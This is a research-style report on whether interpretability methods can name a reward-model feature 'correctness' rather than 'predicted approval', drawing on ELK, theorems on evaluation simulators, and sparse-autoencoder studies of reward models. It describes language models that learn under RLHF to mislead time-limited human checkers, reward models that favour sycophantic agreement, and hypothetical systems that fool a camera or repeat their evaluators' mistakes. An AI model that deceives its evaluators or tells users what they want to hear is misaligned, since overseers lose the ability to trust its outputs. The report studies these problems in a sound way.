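# Can a feature inside a reward model be named "correctness" when humans supply the labels?

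## Reward models, their internal features and how a feature gets its name

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and scores the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls the prevailing approach to aligning language models with human values. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model stands in for human judges, who are too slow and expensive to read every answer the language model writes during training.

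A reward model scores an answer without giving reasons. An answer may score highly because it is right, because it is long and confident, or because it agrees with the person who asked. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, try to find out which by locating parts of the network that respond to some property of the text and giving each part a name. It is disputed whether that name can ever be "correctness", since the people who check the name are much like the people whose preferences trained the network.

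### Training on preferences

A reward model is trained on prompts that each come with two answers. A grader, usually a paid annotator or an ordinary user, has picked one (the "chosen" answer) over the other (the "rejected" one). In the standard construction, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer adds a small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer converts the network's internal state at the answer's last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number, r.

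To turn two scores into a prediction, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. With the strength written as e^r, the formula becomes:

P(chosen beats rejected) = e^(r_c) / (e^(r_c) + e^(r_r)) = σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

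The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

Loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

Suppose a grader, asked for Australia's capital, chose the answer "Canberra" over "Sydney". Early in training, the model scores Canberra 1.0 and Sydney 2.0. The difference, Canberra minus Sydney, is −1, so the model predicts a 0.27 chance that the grader picks Canberra, and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights until, say, Canberra scores 2.5 and Sydney 0.5. The difference is then 2, the predicted chance is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Adding ten to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference.

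If the grader believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the two answers would swap places in the data and training would raise the score of "Sydney". The loss would be calculated in the same way, because it depends on which answer the grader preferred, not on which city is the capital.

Lambert also describes a related design, the outcome reward model, which learns from "correct" and "incorrect" labels on tasks such as school mathematics, where someone can check the final result. Outcome models usually use a different loss, but a developer can also train on pairs of correct and incorrect answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The network and the loss are then the same as for ordinary preferences, and only the origin of the labels differs. Inspecting the architecture and the loss therefore won't reveal what a score tracks.

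### Correctness and predicted approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused rewards. The oracle reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of people working under time limits. The proxy reward is the output of a model trained to imitate those verdicts, and it inherits their weaknesses. A high proxy reward may therefore mean that the answer is correct, or only that the model predicts a grader would approve of it. The oracle reward usually depends on human judgment too. In the paper's reading-comprehension data, the "correct" choice is the one that three to five evaluators settled on without a time limit.

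The experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* are weaker than its definitions. The paper reported that RLHF made language models better at convincing human checkers but no better at the task. A later re-analysis in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argues that faults in the set-up may explain much of this result. The reward model scored answers about a story without seeing the story, and the language model saw passages cut so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions had no determinable answer. When the critics restored the full text, used a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They repeated only one of the experiments, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Their finding also matters for reward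 models in general, because a network that never sees the story can score how convincing an argument sounds but not whether it is correct.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It uses factual questions in which the user states a mistaken belief or disputes the right answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The corrections scored higher on most of the rest, so the scores partly reflect factual correctness but don't reliably indicate it.

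Graders may prefer answers that agree with the user partly because the user is sometimes right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate how far each answer in three collections of human preferences agreed with the user. In one of them, HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in the second collection and 1.5 points in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data can reward agreement for a good reason and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. This makes a feature hard to name, because the correct answer and the approved answer are probably the same on most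 training pairs, and a network can do well by tracking either.

### Why researchers look inside

A tester can check what a reward model's score tracks by collecting answers known to be right or wrong and seeing which ones the model scores higher. This works only if the tester knows which answers are right. Every grader has a limit, called the evaluator's horizon in this report, beyond which they can't reliably tell right from wrong. A long proof, a large program or a claim at the edge of scientific knowledge may lie beyond it. The tester then has no answer key and can't distinguish a model that tracks correctness from one that tracks what graders would accept.

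*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known statement of the hope that a network's internals might reveal things that people cannot observe directly. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks good. But a network that correctly predicts the output of a tampered camera must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. If people could read that part of the network, they would learn something that the video does not show.

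The hope for reward models is that the network represents an error internally even when its score does not fall because it was fitted to the verdicts of graders who missed such errors. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue more generally that tests of inputs and outputs may miss some dangerous behaviour, including answers tailored to a user's beliefs. They also cite an encouraging result from a language model, in which one internal feature matched a standard language task better than the dataset's official labels did, though someone still had to decide that the official labels were wrong.

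### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

When a network processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, x, for every token. These numbers are called activations. A feature is a unit or a direction in the space of these vectors that responds to some property of the input. Researchers at first studied single units ("neurons"), but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Most work now looks for directions, which are weighted combinations of many units.

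If a researcher already has a property in mind, the simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the property off the activations. A difference-of-means probe needs only two averages. The researcher collects examples with the property and examples without it, averages the activations of each group to get μ₊ and μ₋, and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋, and the reading for a new input is s(x) = w · x

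The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If activations had only two entries, with averages of (3, 1) for answers labelled correct and (1, 1) for answers labelled incorrect, then w would be (2, 0), and the probe's output would depend only on the first entry.

A sparse autoencoder starts without any property in mind. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. An encoder calculates how strongly each dictionary entry is present, giving a list z, and a decoder adds the entries back together to give a reconstruction, x̂:

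z = f(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here f is a simple nonlinear function, b is an offset, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number or size of the active entries:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

A larger λ forces the network to use fewer entries. Shi and colleagues, who applied the method to reward models, used a variant that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. Only the 64 strongest of their dictionary's 16,384 entries could be active at once.

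This loss uses no human labels, which is the method's appeal. But people still choose the autoencoder's training text, and that choice affects which features it learns. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text had one. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so any name given to an entry applies to part of an approximate copy. When researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstruction from a dictionary with 16 million entries, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

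### Three ways to attach a name

An autoencoder's features are numbered rather than named. The oldest way to name one is to read its top-activating examples. A researcher runs a large body of text through the network, sorts the passages by how strongly the feature responds, and looks for what the top twenty or fifty have in common. The result depends on the researcher's judgement, both in choosing the text and in deciding what the passages share. Sharkey and colleagues warn that readers project their own concepts onto networks that may be using unfamiliar ones, and that the method often produces a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. To name a feature "correct", the researcher also has to know which passages are correct, and so cannot apply the word to passages they are unable to judge.

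Reading passages by hand is slow, and researchers soon handed the job to language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out the procedure that most later work follows:

1. A describing model, in their case GPT-4, receives text excerpts in which every token stands next to the neuron's activation on it, and writes a short explanation.
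2. A simulating model receives the explanation and new text, without the activations, and guesses how strongly the neuron would respond to each token.
3. The researchers compare the guesses with the real activations. The closer the match, the higher the explanation's score.

On a companion page of the same title, OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, and noted that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, later estimated that naming 1.5 million features would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on the model that writes the explanations, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. It also found that the explanations resembled human ones.

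That resemblance is reassuring if the aim is to save labour, but it does not make the describing model an independent check. GPT-4 learned from human writing, and OpenAI then trained it further on human preferences, so its idea of a correct or well-argued answer comes from people at both stages. People also wrote its instructions. The usual way to check its work is to compare it with human readers. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant features were to safety on a scale of one to five, and it gave the same rating as human annotators for over 80 percent of a sample of 500. This shows that GPT-4o can replace the annotators. The simulation score is a harder test because it compares an explanation with the network's real activations. But if the simulating model shares the graders' blind spots, it will make much the same guesses from "correct statements" as from "statements that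 look correct", and the two explanations will get much the same score.

When researchers fit a probe, they choose the feature's name first. They decide to look for correctness, gather answers, have people mark each one as correct or incorrect, and compute w from the marked examples. The human labels therefore help determine the feature itself, whereas in the other two procedures people's judgments describe a feature already found. Sharkey and colleagues add two cautions. A probe can find only concepts that its makers have defined well enough to label, and it detects correlation, so it may succeed on activations that the network never uses to produce its output. Human labels can also influence the other procedures. Shi and colleagues chose which of their 16,384 features to describe by ranking them on how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers, and much of that division into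 chosen and rejected came from human preferences.

### Measuring how well a name fits

Researchers commonly report the quality of a probe or a feature as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The number has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a randomly picked positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly picked negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the order is reversed. Take four answers with these readings:

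| Answer | Probe reading | In fact | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | right |
| B | 0.6 | wrong | right |
| C | 0.4 | right | wrong |
| D | 0.1 | wrong | wrong |

If the labels follow the facts, A and C are positives and B and D are negatives, which gives four pairs to compare. The positive ranks above the negative in every pair except C and B, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. If the labels follow the grader's verdicts, A and B are the positives and both rank above C and D, so the AUROC is 1. A researcher who has only the grader's verdicts would therefore report a perfect probe for correctness.

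## The circularity argument, step by step

The table of four answers above shows the facts next to the grader's verdicts. A researcher who studies a real reward model usually has only the verdicts, and that is why the name "correctness" is open to doubt. The argument against the name runs as follows:

1. To name a feature, a researcher has to compare its values with what the name predicts on some set of examples.
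2. To test the name "correctness", the researcher needs a verdict on whether each example is right, and verdicts come from people or from tools that people have built and checked.
3. Verdicts are reliable only up to the evaluator's horizon.
4. Within the horizon, the answers that are correct and the answers that graders approve of are mostly the same.
5. Therefore the examples cannot choose between "correctness" and "predicted approval" for answers beyond the horizon.

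The distinction between correctness and approval makes little difference on an easy question about Australia's capital, where either kind of feature has a high value for "Canberra" and a low one for "Sydney". It matters more for a long program with a fault that no grader would find. A correctness feature would have a low value on that program, which could help the developer detect the fault, while an approval feature would have a high value and seem to confirm the graders' mistake.

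The examples used to test a feature limit what its name can mean. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a label belongs to a feature together with the set of examples used to test it. If the honest statements in a test set also happen to be the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the same feature equally well, and a different set might favour either. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. For correctness and approval, the equivalent test would be a disagreement case, an answer on which the two names predict different values.

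Sparse autoencoders have a similar difficulty if two properties always change together in their training text, even though they learn features without labels and so may seem to fall outside the premise about verdicts. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant that provably recovers separate concepts when the data vary enough. If sentiment and topic always shift together, however, what it recovers corresponds to neither one alone. An autoencoder trained on answers where correctness and approval coincide may likewise learn one feature for both.

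Artificially changing the feature and watching the score also can't show whether the feature represents correctness or predicted approval. If the score rises when a researcher turns the feature up, the reward model uses the feature, but the score would rise whichever of the two it represents.

The weakest premise is the one containing "mostly". Graders make mistakes that other people later catch, and those mistakes are evidence about whether the feature tracks correctness or approval. If the two agreed on every answer anyone could check, no example would separate them.

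### What the examples are worth in numbers

Bayes' theorem gives the weight of that evidence. For two rival names it reads:

odds after the examples = odds before × P(feature values | correctness) / P(feature values | approval)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 answers that the graders judged rightly, so "correctness" and "approval" predict the same feature value for each one. Suppose the feature is also noisy and differs from the prediction of its true name 10 percent of the time. If it matches the shared prediction on 900 answers and misses on 100, the probability of that result is 0.9⁹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰ under both names, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

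The 1,000 answers leave a researcher's odds unchanged, whether they began at 3 to 1 in favour of correctness or 1 to 3. Another 100,000 answers of the same kind would not change them either. The 1,000 answers do count against names such as "length" or "politeness", which predict different values on many of them. A researcher can therefore truthfully report that "correctness" passed a large test, even though the test could not distinguish it from its most serious rival.

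Now add 20 answers that the graders misjudged, as someone later showed. On these the two names predict opposite values. The feature follows correctness on 18 and the graders' verdict on 2:

P(values | correctness) = 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²

P(values | approval) = 0.1¹⁸ × 0.9²

Likelihood ratio = 9¹⁸ / 9² = 9¹⁶ ≈ 1.85 × 10¹⁵

Twenty answers would move someone from odds of a million to one against correctness to nearly two billion to one in favour, a shift that 100,000 answers could not produce.

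The exact figure is unreliable because it depends heavily on the assumed noise rate. With 40 percent noise, each case multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 9, and the ratio falls to 1.5¹⁶, or about 657. The calculation also assumes that the 20 cases are independent. If all 20 were physics answers in which the graders overlooked a missing unit, the feature might respond only to missing units, and the 20 cases would provide little more evidence than one. The ratio also compares only the two names the researcher thought of.

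One further name is hard to get rid of. Somebody found those 20 errors, and that person is a better grader than the people who made them. "Approval by the better grader" predicts the same values as "correctness" on every answer in the test:

| Answers | Correctness | Approval by the first graders | Approval by the better grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that everyone judged rightly | 900 match | 900 match | 900 match |
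| 20 errors that the better grader found | 18 match | 2 match | 18 match |
| Wrong answers that the better grader also accepts | predicts low values | predicts high values | predicts high values |

If the three names start with equal probabilities, "approval by the first graders" drops to about 3 in 10¹⁶, and the other two end at one half each. Only answers of the kind in the last row would distinguish those two, and nobody involved can identify such an answer. An even better grader could identify one, but would introduce a fourth name in the same way.

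### The vault and the regress of better graders

This regress comes from the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, in which a camera films a diamond in a vault and a predictor forecasts the camera's video. Christiano and colleagues proposed adding a "reporter" that takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions in words, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Developers would train the reporter on scenarios so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in scenarios that people cannot follow.

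At least two reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the planned actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. An earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, drew a similar contrast between an "intended policy" and an "instrumental policy".

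On scenarios that people understand, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same training loss. Their answers differ when a thief takes the diamond but leaves the camera image unchanged. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that the human simulator must give the same answer for two worlds that look the same on camera, while the direct translator can tell them apart.

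Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay about the report, explains why using a long list of questions and answers. If the list has no errors, the rules "tell the truth" and "tell what the questioner thinks is the truth" fit it equally well. If it contains one error, only the second rule still fits exactly.

Christiano and colleagues then tried to build training data that would favour the direct translator, and each attempt used a better grader:

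- *The person who runs the vault supplies the labels.* An operator who has just exploited a weakness in the camera knows that the video is false, even if observers are fooled. Suppose the software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator uses number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 90 and 17 and suspects nothing. A simulator of that observer now gives wrong answers in training. But a simulator of a very thorough observer, who checks all 100, gives right ones. It would still miss an attack based on some property of transistors that no human understands.
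- *AI assistants help people to understand more.* The labels then cover attacks that depend on newly learned physics. A reporter can match them by simulating the best-informed human that the available computing power could produce. Training may teach the predictor things that no affordable amount of assisted science could teach a person, and on those this reporter would fail too.
- *People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best.* That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could no longer use it to answer the question they started with.

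*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) approaches the regress differently, by training a language model on evaluators of differing quality and then, in use, asking for the answer that an "ideal" evaluator would accept. This turns the sequence of better graders into training data. But no ideal evaluator appears in that data, so the model has to extrapolate. The result might be the truth, or it might be what a somewhat more careful version of the best evaluator in the data would accept.

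The regress is less damaging than it first appears. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that could not fail, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe one possible case where it failed. They did not argue that such cases are likely, and they found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. The rival name also changes at every step. "What a hurried annotator would approve" differs from correctness on many ordinary answers, while "what the best-informed human could ever work out" differs only on answers that no human could check. Either of the names that survive a test against specialists would serve a developer well who wants to catch faults that specialists find but annotators miss.

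A reward model may also not track a better grader's approval, because training on annotators' preferences rewards the network for predicting those annotators. Such training does little to make the network model the specialist who reviews their work years later, except to the extent that the specialist and the annotators are both often right. This reply is weaker for a reward model built on a language model that has been trained on a lot of text by specialists. It fails against the thorough observer in the vault, because a network can simulate a more thorough version of its own graders without having encountered one in training.

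### Two theorems about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize part of this argument using causal influence diagrams, which chart cause and effect with three kinds of node. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for the rewards it receives. Arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

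One of their examples is an AI system that predicts whether computer code is correct. Y is whether the code is correct, D is the system's prediction, E is the human engineer's verdict, and U is the reward, which is 1 if D equals E and 0 otherwise. For ordinary code, the engineer can tell whether it works, so the causal diagram has an arrow from Y to E. For code with very subtle faults, that arrow is absent, and the engineer has to guess from other signs. Neither case has an arrow directly from Y to U, because developers cannot reward a system based on a fact they do not observe.

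Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the one the system itself considers most probable. They call a system an "evaluation simulator" if it gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable. This is the human simulator again, except that the evaluator need not be human. Their theorems concern "robustly capable" systems, which respond optimally to any change in the probabilities of their environment.

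By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable system is dishonest if its evaluator makes learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can see, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose programs of a certain type are faulty 70 percent of the time, but the engineer passes 90 percent of them. The best guess about such a program is "faulty", but the best guess about the verdict is "correct", so answering "correct" earns the reward nine times in ten. If the engineer instead misjudged one program in ten at random, the most probable verdict would still be the true one, and honest answers would earn the most reward.

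In Theorem 5.2 the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals, "give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer". Both lead to the same behaviour in training, so a system that pursues the evaluator's answer does as well as possible in training. On code that fools the evaluator, the same system repeats the evaluator's mistake. The training method may produce this system if it is indifferent between capable systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could return either.

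The paper's title overstates this result. Theorem 5.2 rules out certainty for methods that are indifferent in this sense. It does not show that the evaluation simulator is probable, and it does not apply to a method known to favour honest systems. Theorem 5.1 has a stronger conclusion but also a stronger assumption, that the network responds perfectly to every change in its environment, which no real network does. Christiano and colleagues expected a small number of errors to be tolerable if training already favoured the honest reporter. For instance, if a reporter needs only 10,000 training examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do little harm.

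### From training a system to naming a feature

Both theorems are about the answers a system gives after training, not the features inside it. A researcher who wants to name a feature starts with a trained network and asks what one part of it does.

The gap is small for a probe, because fitting a probe to graders' verdicts is a kind of training. If the graders make learnable mistakes and the activations contain enough information to predict them, the best-fitting probe will reproduce them. If the verdicts are all correct, a probe for correctness and a probe for approval fit equally well, and the fitting procedure may return either.

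To extend Theorem 5.2 to a feature the researcher did not fit, one has to treat naming as the thing being trained. The input is a list of feature values and verdicts, and the output is a name. The same reasoning applies if both names fit the list equally well but predict different values somewhere outside it, and the researcher has no other reason to prefer one.

That last condition is strong. Friedl and colleagues prove their result for training that depends only on a system's behaviour, but interpretability researchers can also examine what a feature depends on, where in the network it arises and what other features exist alongside it. For the circularity argument to hold in full, all of this evidence would also need a likelihood ratio of about 1, and nobody has proved that it does. Researchers are looking for evidence with a different ratio when they search for a model of the grader inside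 a network or test whether a feature's values are logically consistent.

Theorem 5.1 is also somewhat encouraging for people who look inside networks. In the proof, the dishonest system has an accurate model of the world, but its answer departs from that model because matching the evaluator's verdict earns a higher reward. By analogy, a reward model whose score reproduces its graders' mistakes may still contain a feature that tracks correctness. The theorem gives a reason to distrust the score, but not every feature behind it. It also doesn't guarantee that a correctness feature exists, because the proof derives the accurate world model only by assuming near-perfect capability.

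Friedl and colleagues suggest that future methods might use interpretability to give feedback during training. Their theorems would not apply to such a method, since it would no longer depend on behaviour alone. But developers who wanted to reward a system for agreeing with its own correctness feature would first have to find that feature and name it correctly.

### Is the argument circular?

A circular argument assumes what it sets out to prove, and some ways of naming a feature come close to this. If the same annotators supply the preferences that train a reward model, the labels that fit a probe and the verdicts that test the probe, a high AUROC shows mainly that the annotators' judgements are consistent. A researcher would be arguing in a circle if they accepted a feature's values on unreadable proofs as evidence that the feature recognizes correct proofs.

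Most researchers do neither. When a grader multiplies 17 by 23 and confirms that an answer of 391 is right, the verdict does not depend on the reward model. These verdicts are independent evidence, but they support two names for the feature at once. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, which means that the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis. More evidence cannot fix a circular argument, but the right kind can reduce underdetermination, as the 20 grader errors did.

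The evaluator's horizon can also move. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, a planet too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone could check by looking. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it by telescope within about a degree of the predicted position. Researchers can likewise record a feature's values on open problems now and compare them with the solutions later. If the feature did well, it would have passed a test whose answers were beyond everyone's horizon when it was set, but it would remain untested on problems that are still unsolved.

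The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar problem using an invented word, "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two statements imply different colours for any emerald first examined after *t*.

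One objection is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that whether a definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a time. Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it successfully in many earlier predictions.

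Predicted approval agrees with correctness on the answers that people can check and differs from it on the others, much as grue agrees with green on emeralds examined before time *t* and differs from it on the rest. The researcher is better off than Goodman's gem expert in one way, because a grader's error can separate correctness from that grader's approval, while no emerald examined before *t* can separate green from grue. But the approval hypothesis is harder to dismiss than grue, because developers train reward models to predict approval, and nobody has a serious reason to expect grue emeralds. Entrenchment doesn't rule it out either, since "approval" is as familiar a word as "correct".

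### What simplicity might add

When the likelihood ratio is 1, any preference between the names has to come from the prior odds, and the usual basis for one is simplicity. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a mapping between two sets of concepts. But the mapping gets longer as the concepts become more different. If the predictor represents the world atom by atom, the mapping for "diamond" may be very long, and at some point the model of human reasoning becomes shorter. They thought penalizing computing time was more promising, because a direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, but they could not show that this would always favour the direct translator.

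Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reached a more pessimistic result on a related problem. They asked whether an observer could infer what people want from what they do, without knowing how rational they are. Any behaviour fits any set of wants, given a suitable account of how the person turns wants into actions. Someone who always chooses tea may like tea and choose well, or dislike tea and reliably choose badly. They argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one, because a short instruction can reverse both the wants and the way of choosing. Other absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just acts this way, are simpler than the sensible one. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people that can't come from observing behaviour.

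A grader's verdicts similarly depend on two unknowns, what is true and how the grader judges. Someone who knew only the verdicts couldn't tell whether they were reliable reports or systematic errors. The theorem does not carry over directly, however, because there is evidence about facts besides verdicts. A faulty program crashes whatever the engineer thought of it, whereas the only evidence of what a person wants is what that person says and does.

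It is also unclear why the simpler name should be the true one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls "simplicity" vague and doubts that it matters much to practical decisions. It also quotes Sterkenburg, who derives a preference for simple hypotheses from statistical learning theory without assuming that the truth is simple. But the standard guarantees in that theory cover new examples drawn from the same source as the old ones. They do not cover answers beyond the evaluator's horizon, because these differ systematically from the answers graders could check.

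Simplicity may not favour a correctness feature in a reward model. According to the post on naive alignment, a system that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to predict what they would say. A reward model's entire task is to predict people, so an approval feature would add almost no complexity. On the other hand, the simplest way to predict a competent grader may be to work out whether the answer is right and then adjust for the grader's habits, such as favouring long or confident answers. A network that did this would contain a correctness feature as one step in its calculation of approval. A researcher could find either feature, or a mixture of the two, and name it "correctness".

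## Features that have been named inside reward models

Researchers have found features in reward models that respond to web links, thanks, refusals, insults and calculations. They found most of these with sparse autoencoders and chose their names by reading the text that activates them. None of the autoencoder studies reports a feature named "correctness". Researchers have used that name only when they fitted a probe to answers that people had already rated for correctness.

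### Links, thanks and "I don't know"

Riggs and Brinkmann made an early attempt to identify features inside a reward model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Their reward model had about seven billion parameters, was built on the open language model GPT-J, and was trained on HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset. They trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features in each.

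Most features hardly affect the score, so the researchers first had to find the ones that do. They took the 2,000 answer pairs with the largest score differences and estimated how much each score would change without each feature. They then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and ran the model again. After guessing what a feature responded to, they wrote new answers to test the guess.

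Experiments supported several guesses. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Features for the parts of a web address lowered the score so much that an answer with a made-up link scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. So did adding a statement that the user was right and the assistant was wrong, even on questions as simple as how many planets are in the solar system.

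The names explain only part of each effect. Removing the features for thanks or concessions usually reduced the score difference without eliminating it. No test prompts worked for the features that seemed to respond to film titles and famous people.

A reader of the post traced two of the features to the training data by counting phrases. Among pairs where only one answer contained "https://", graders rejected that answer 940 times and chose it 199 times. Among pairs where only one answer contained "I don't know", they rejected it 230 times and chose it 165 times. A network that lowers the score of answers with links therefore matches the graders on 83 percent of the link pairs, and one that lowers the score for "I don't know" matches them on 58 percent of the pairs with that phrase. Neither rule depends on whether the link works or whether the assistant could have known the answer.

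### What "safe" means as a name

Shi and colleagues looked for more abstract features in reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly concerned with safety. They ranked the features with a contrast score:

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

Here h_i⁺ is the total activation of feature i over all the chosen answers, h_i⁻ is its total over the rejected ones, and C is the average of h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ across all features. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 would score 200/500 = 0.4 if C were 100. Adding C stops a feature that activates only a few times from getting an extreme score.

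GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that received the highest rating. GPT-4o was instructed to give that rating to features for "unsafe content or refusal", which are opposites, so the rating identifies only a topic. The sign of the contrast score, which comes from the preference labels, determines whether a feature counts as safe or unsafe.

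The descriptions don't always match the signs. Feature 1472 has the highest contrast score, 0.59, so it was more active in the chosen answers, yet GPT-4o described it as responding to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Feature 11702 is in the unsafe group, but GPT-4o's description is about avoiding harm and promoting respect. In one of its example pairs, the user asks how to perform a "backstab" in the video game *Dark Souls*. The chosen answer explains the move, and the rejected answer refuses on safety grounds. "Needless refusal" might fit that example better than "unsafe content".

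The evidence that these features affect the score is stronger. When Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of a refusal feature by five, the scores of 20 chosen answers about safety rose by 1.04 on average, while those of 20 ordinary chat answers rose by 0.02. They also used the features to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, reversed the labels on those pairs, which made up 5 percent of the data, and trained a new model. Accuracy on a safety benchmark fell from 92.3 to 71.8 percent, with no loss on chat. Reversing a random 5 percent left safety accuracy at 92.8 percent.

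Feature scores can also differ from an individual grader's choice. In one training pair, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught. The grader chose an answer that explains how to cover one's tracks over one that advises against it, but the rejected answer scored 2.28 higher on the safety features. Removing the 4 percent of pairs that scored worst on these features raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 percent in the smaller of the two reward models.

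This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to find a correctness feature. A feature reflects a pattern across thousands of judgments by graders, so it can be right about a pair that one grader got wrong, but not when most graders share the mistake.

### Exact contributions and uncertain names

An ordinary reward model makes it hard to say how much any feature contributed to a score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a model called SARM to remove that difficulty. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama language model, discarded the later layers, and connected the features directly to the score:

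r = Σ z_i w_i

Feature i contributes exactly z_i × w_i, where z_i is its activation and w_i is a weight learned from preferences. The design did not make the model worse. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a well-known conventional model.

The names are less exact than the contributions. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activate each feature, and it also rated how consistent the passages were. Some of the published examples are:

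| Feature | Name | Weight (×10⁻⁴) | One passage that activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.0 | A remark that an approach makes code reusable |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.6 | The same remark about reusable code |
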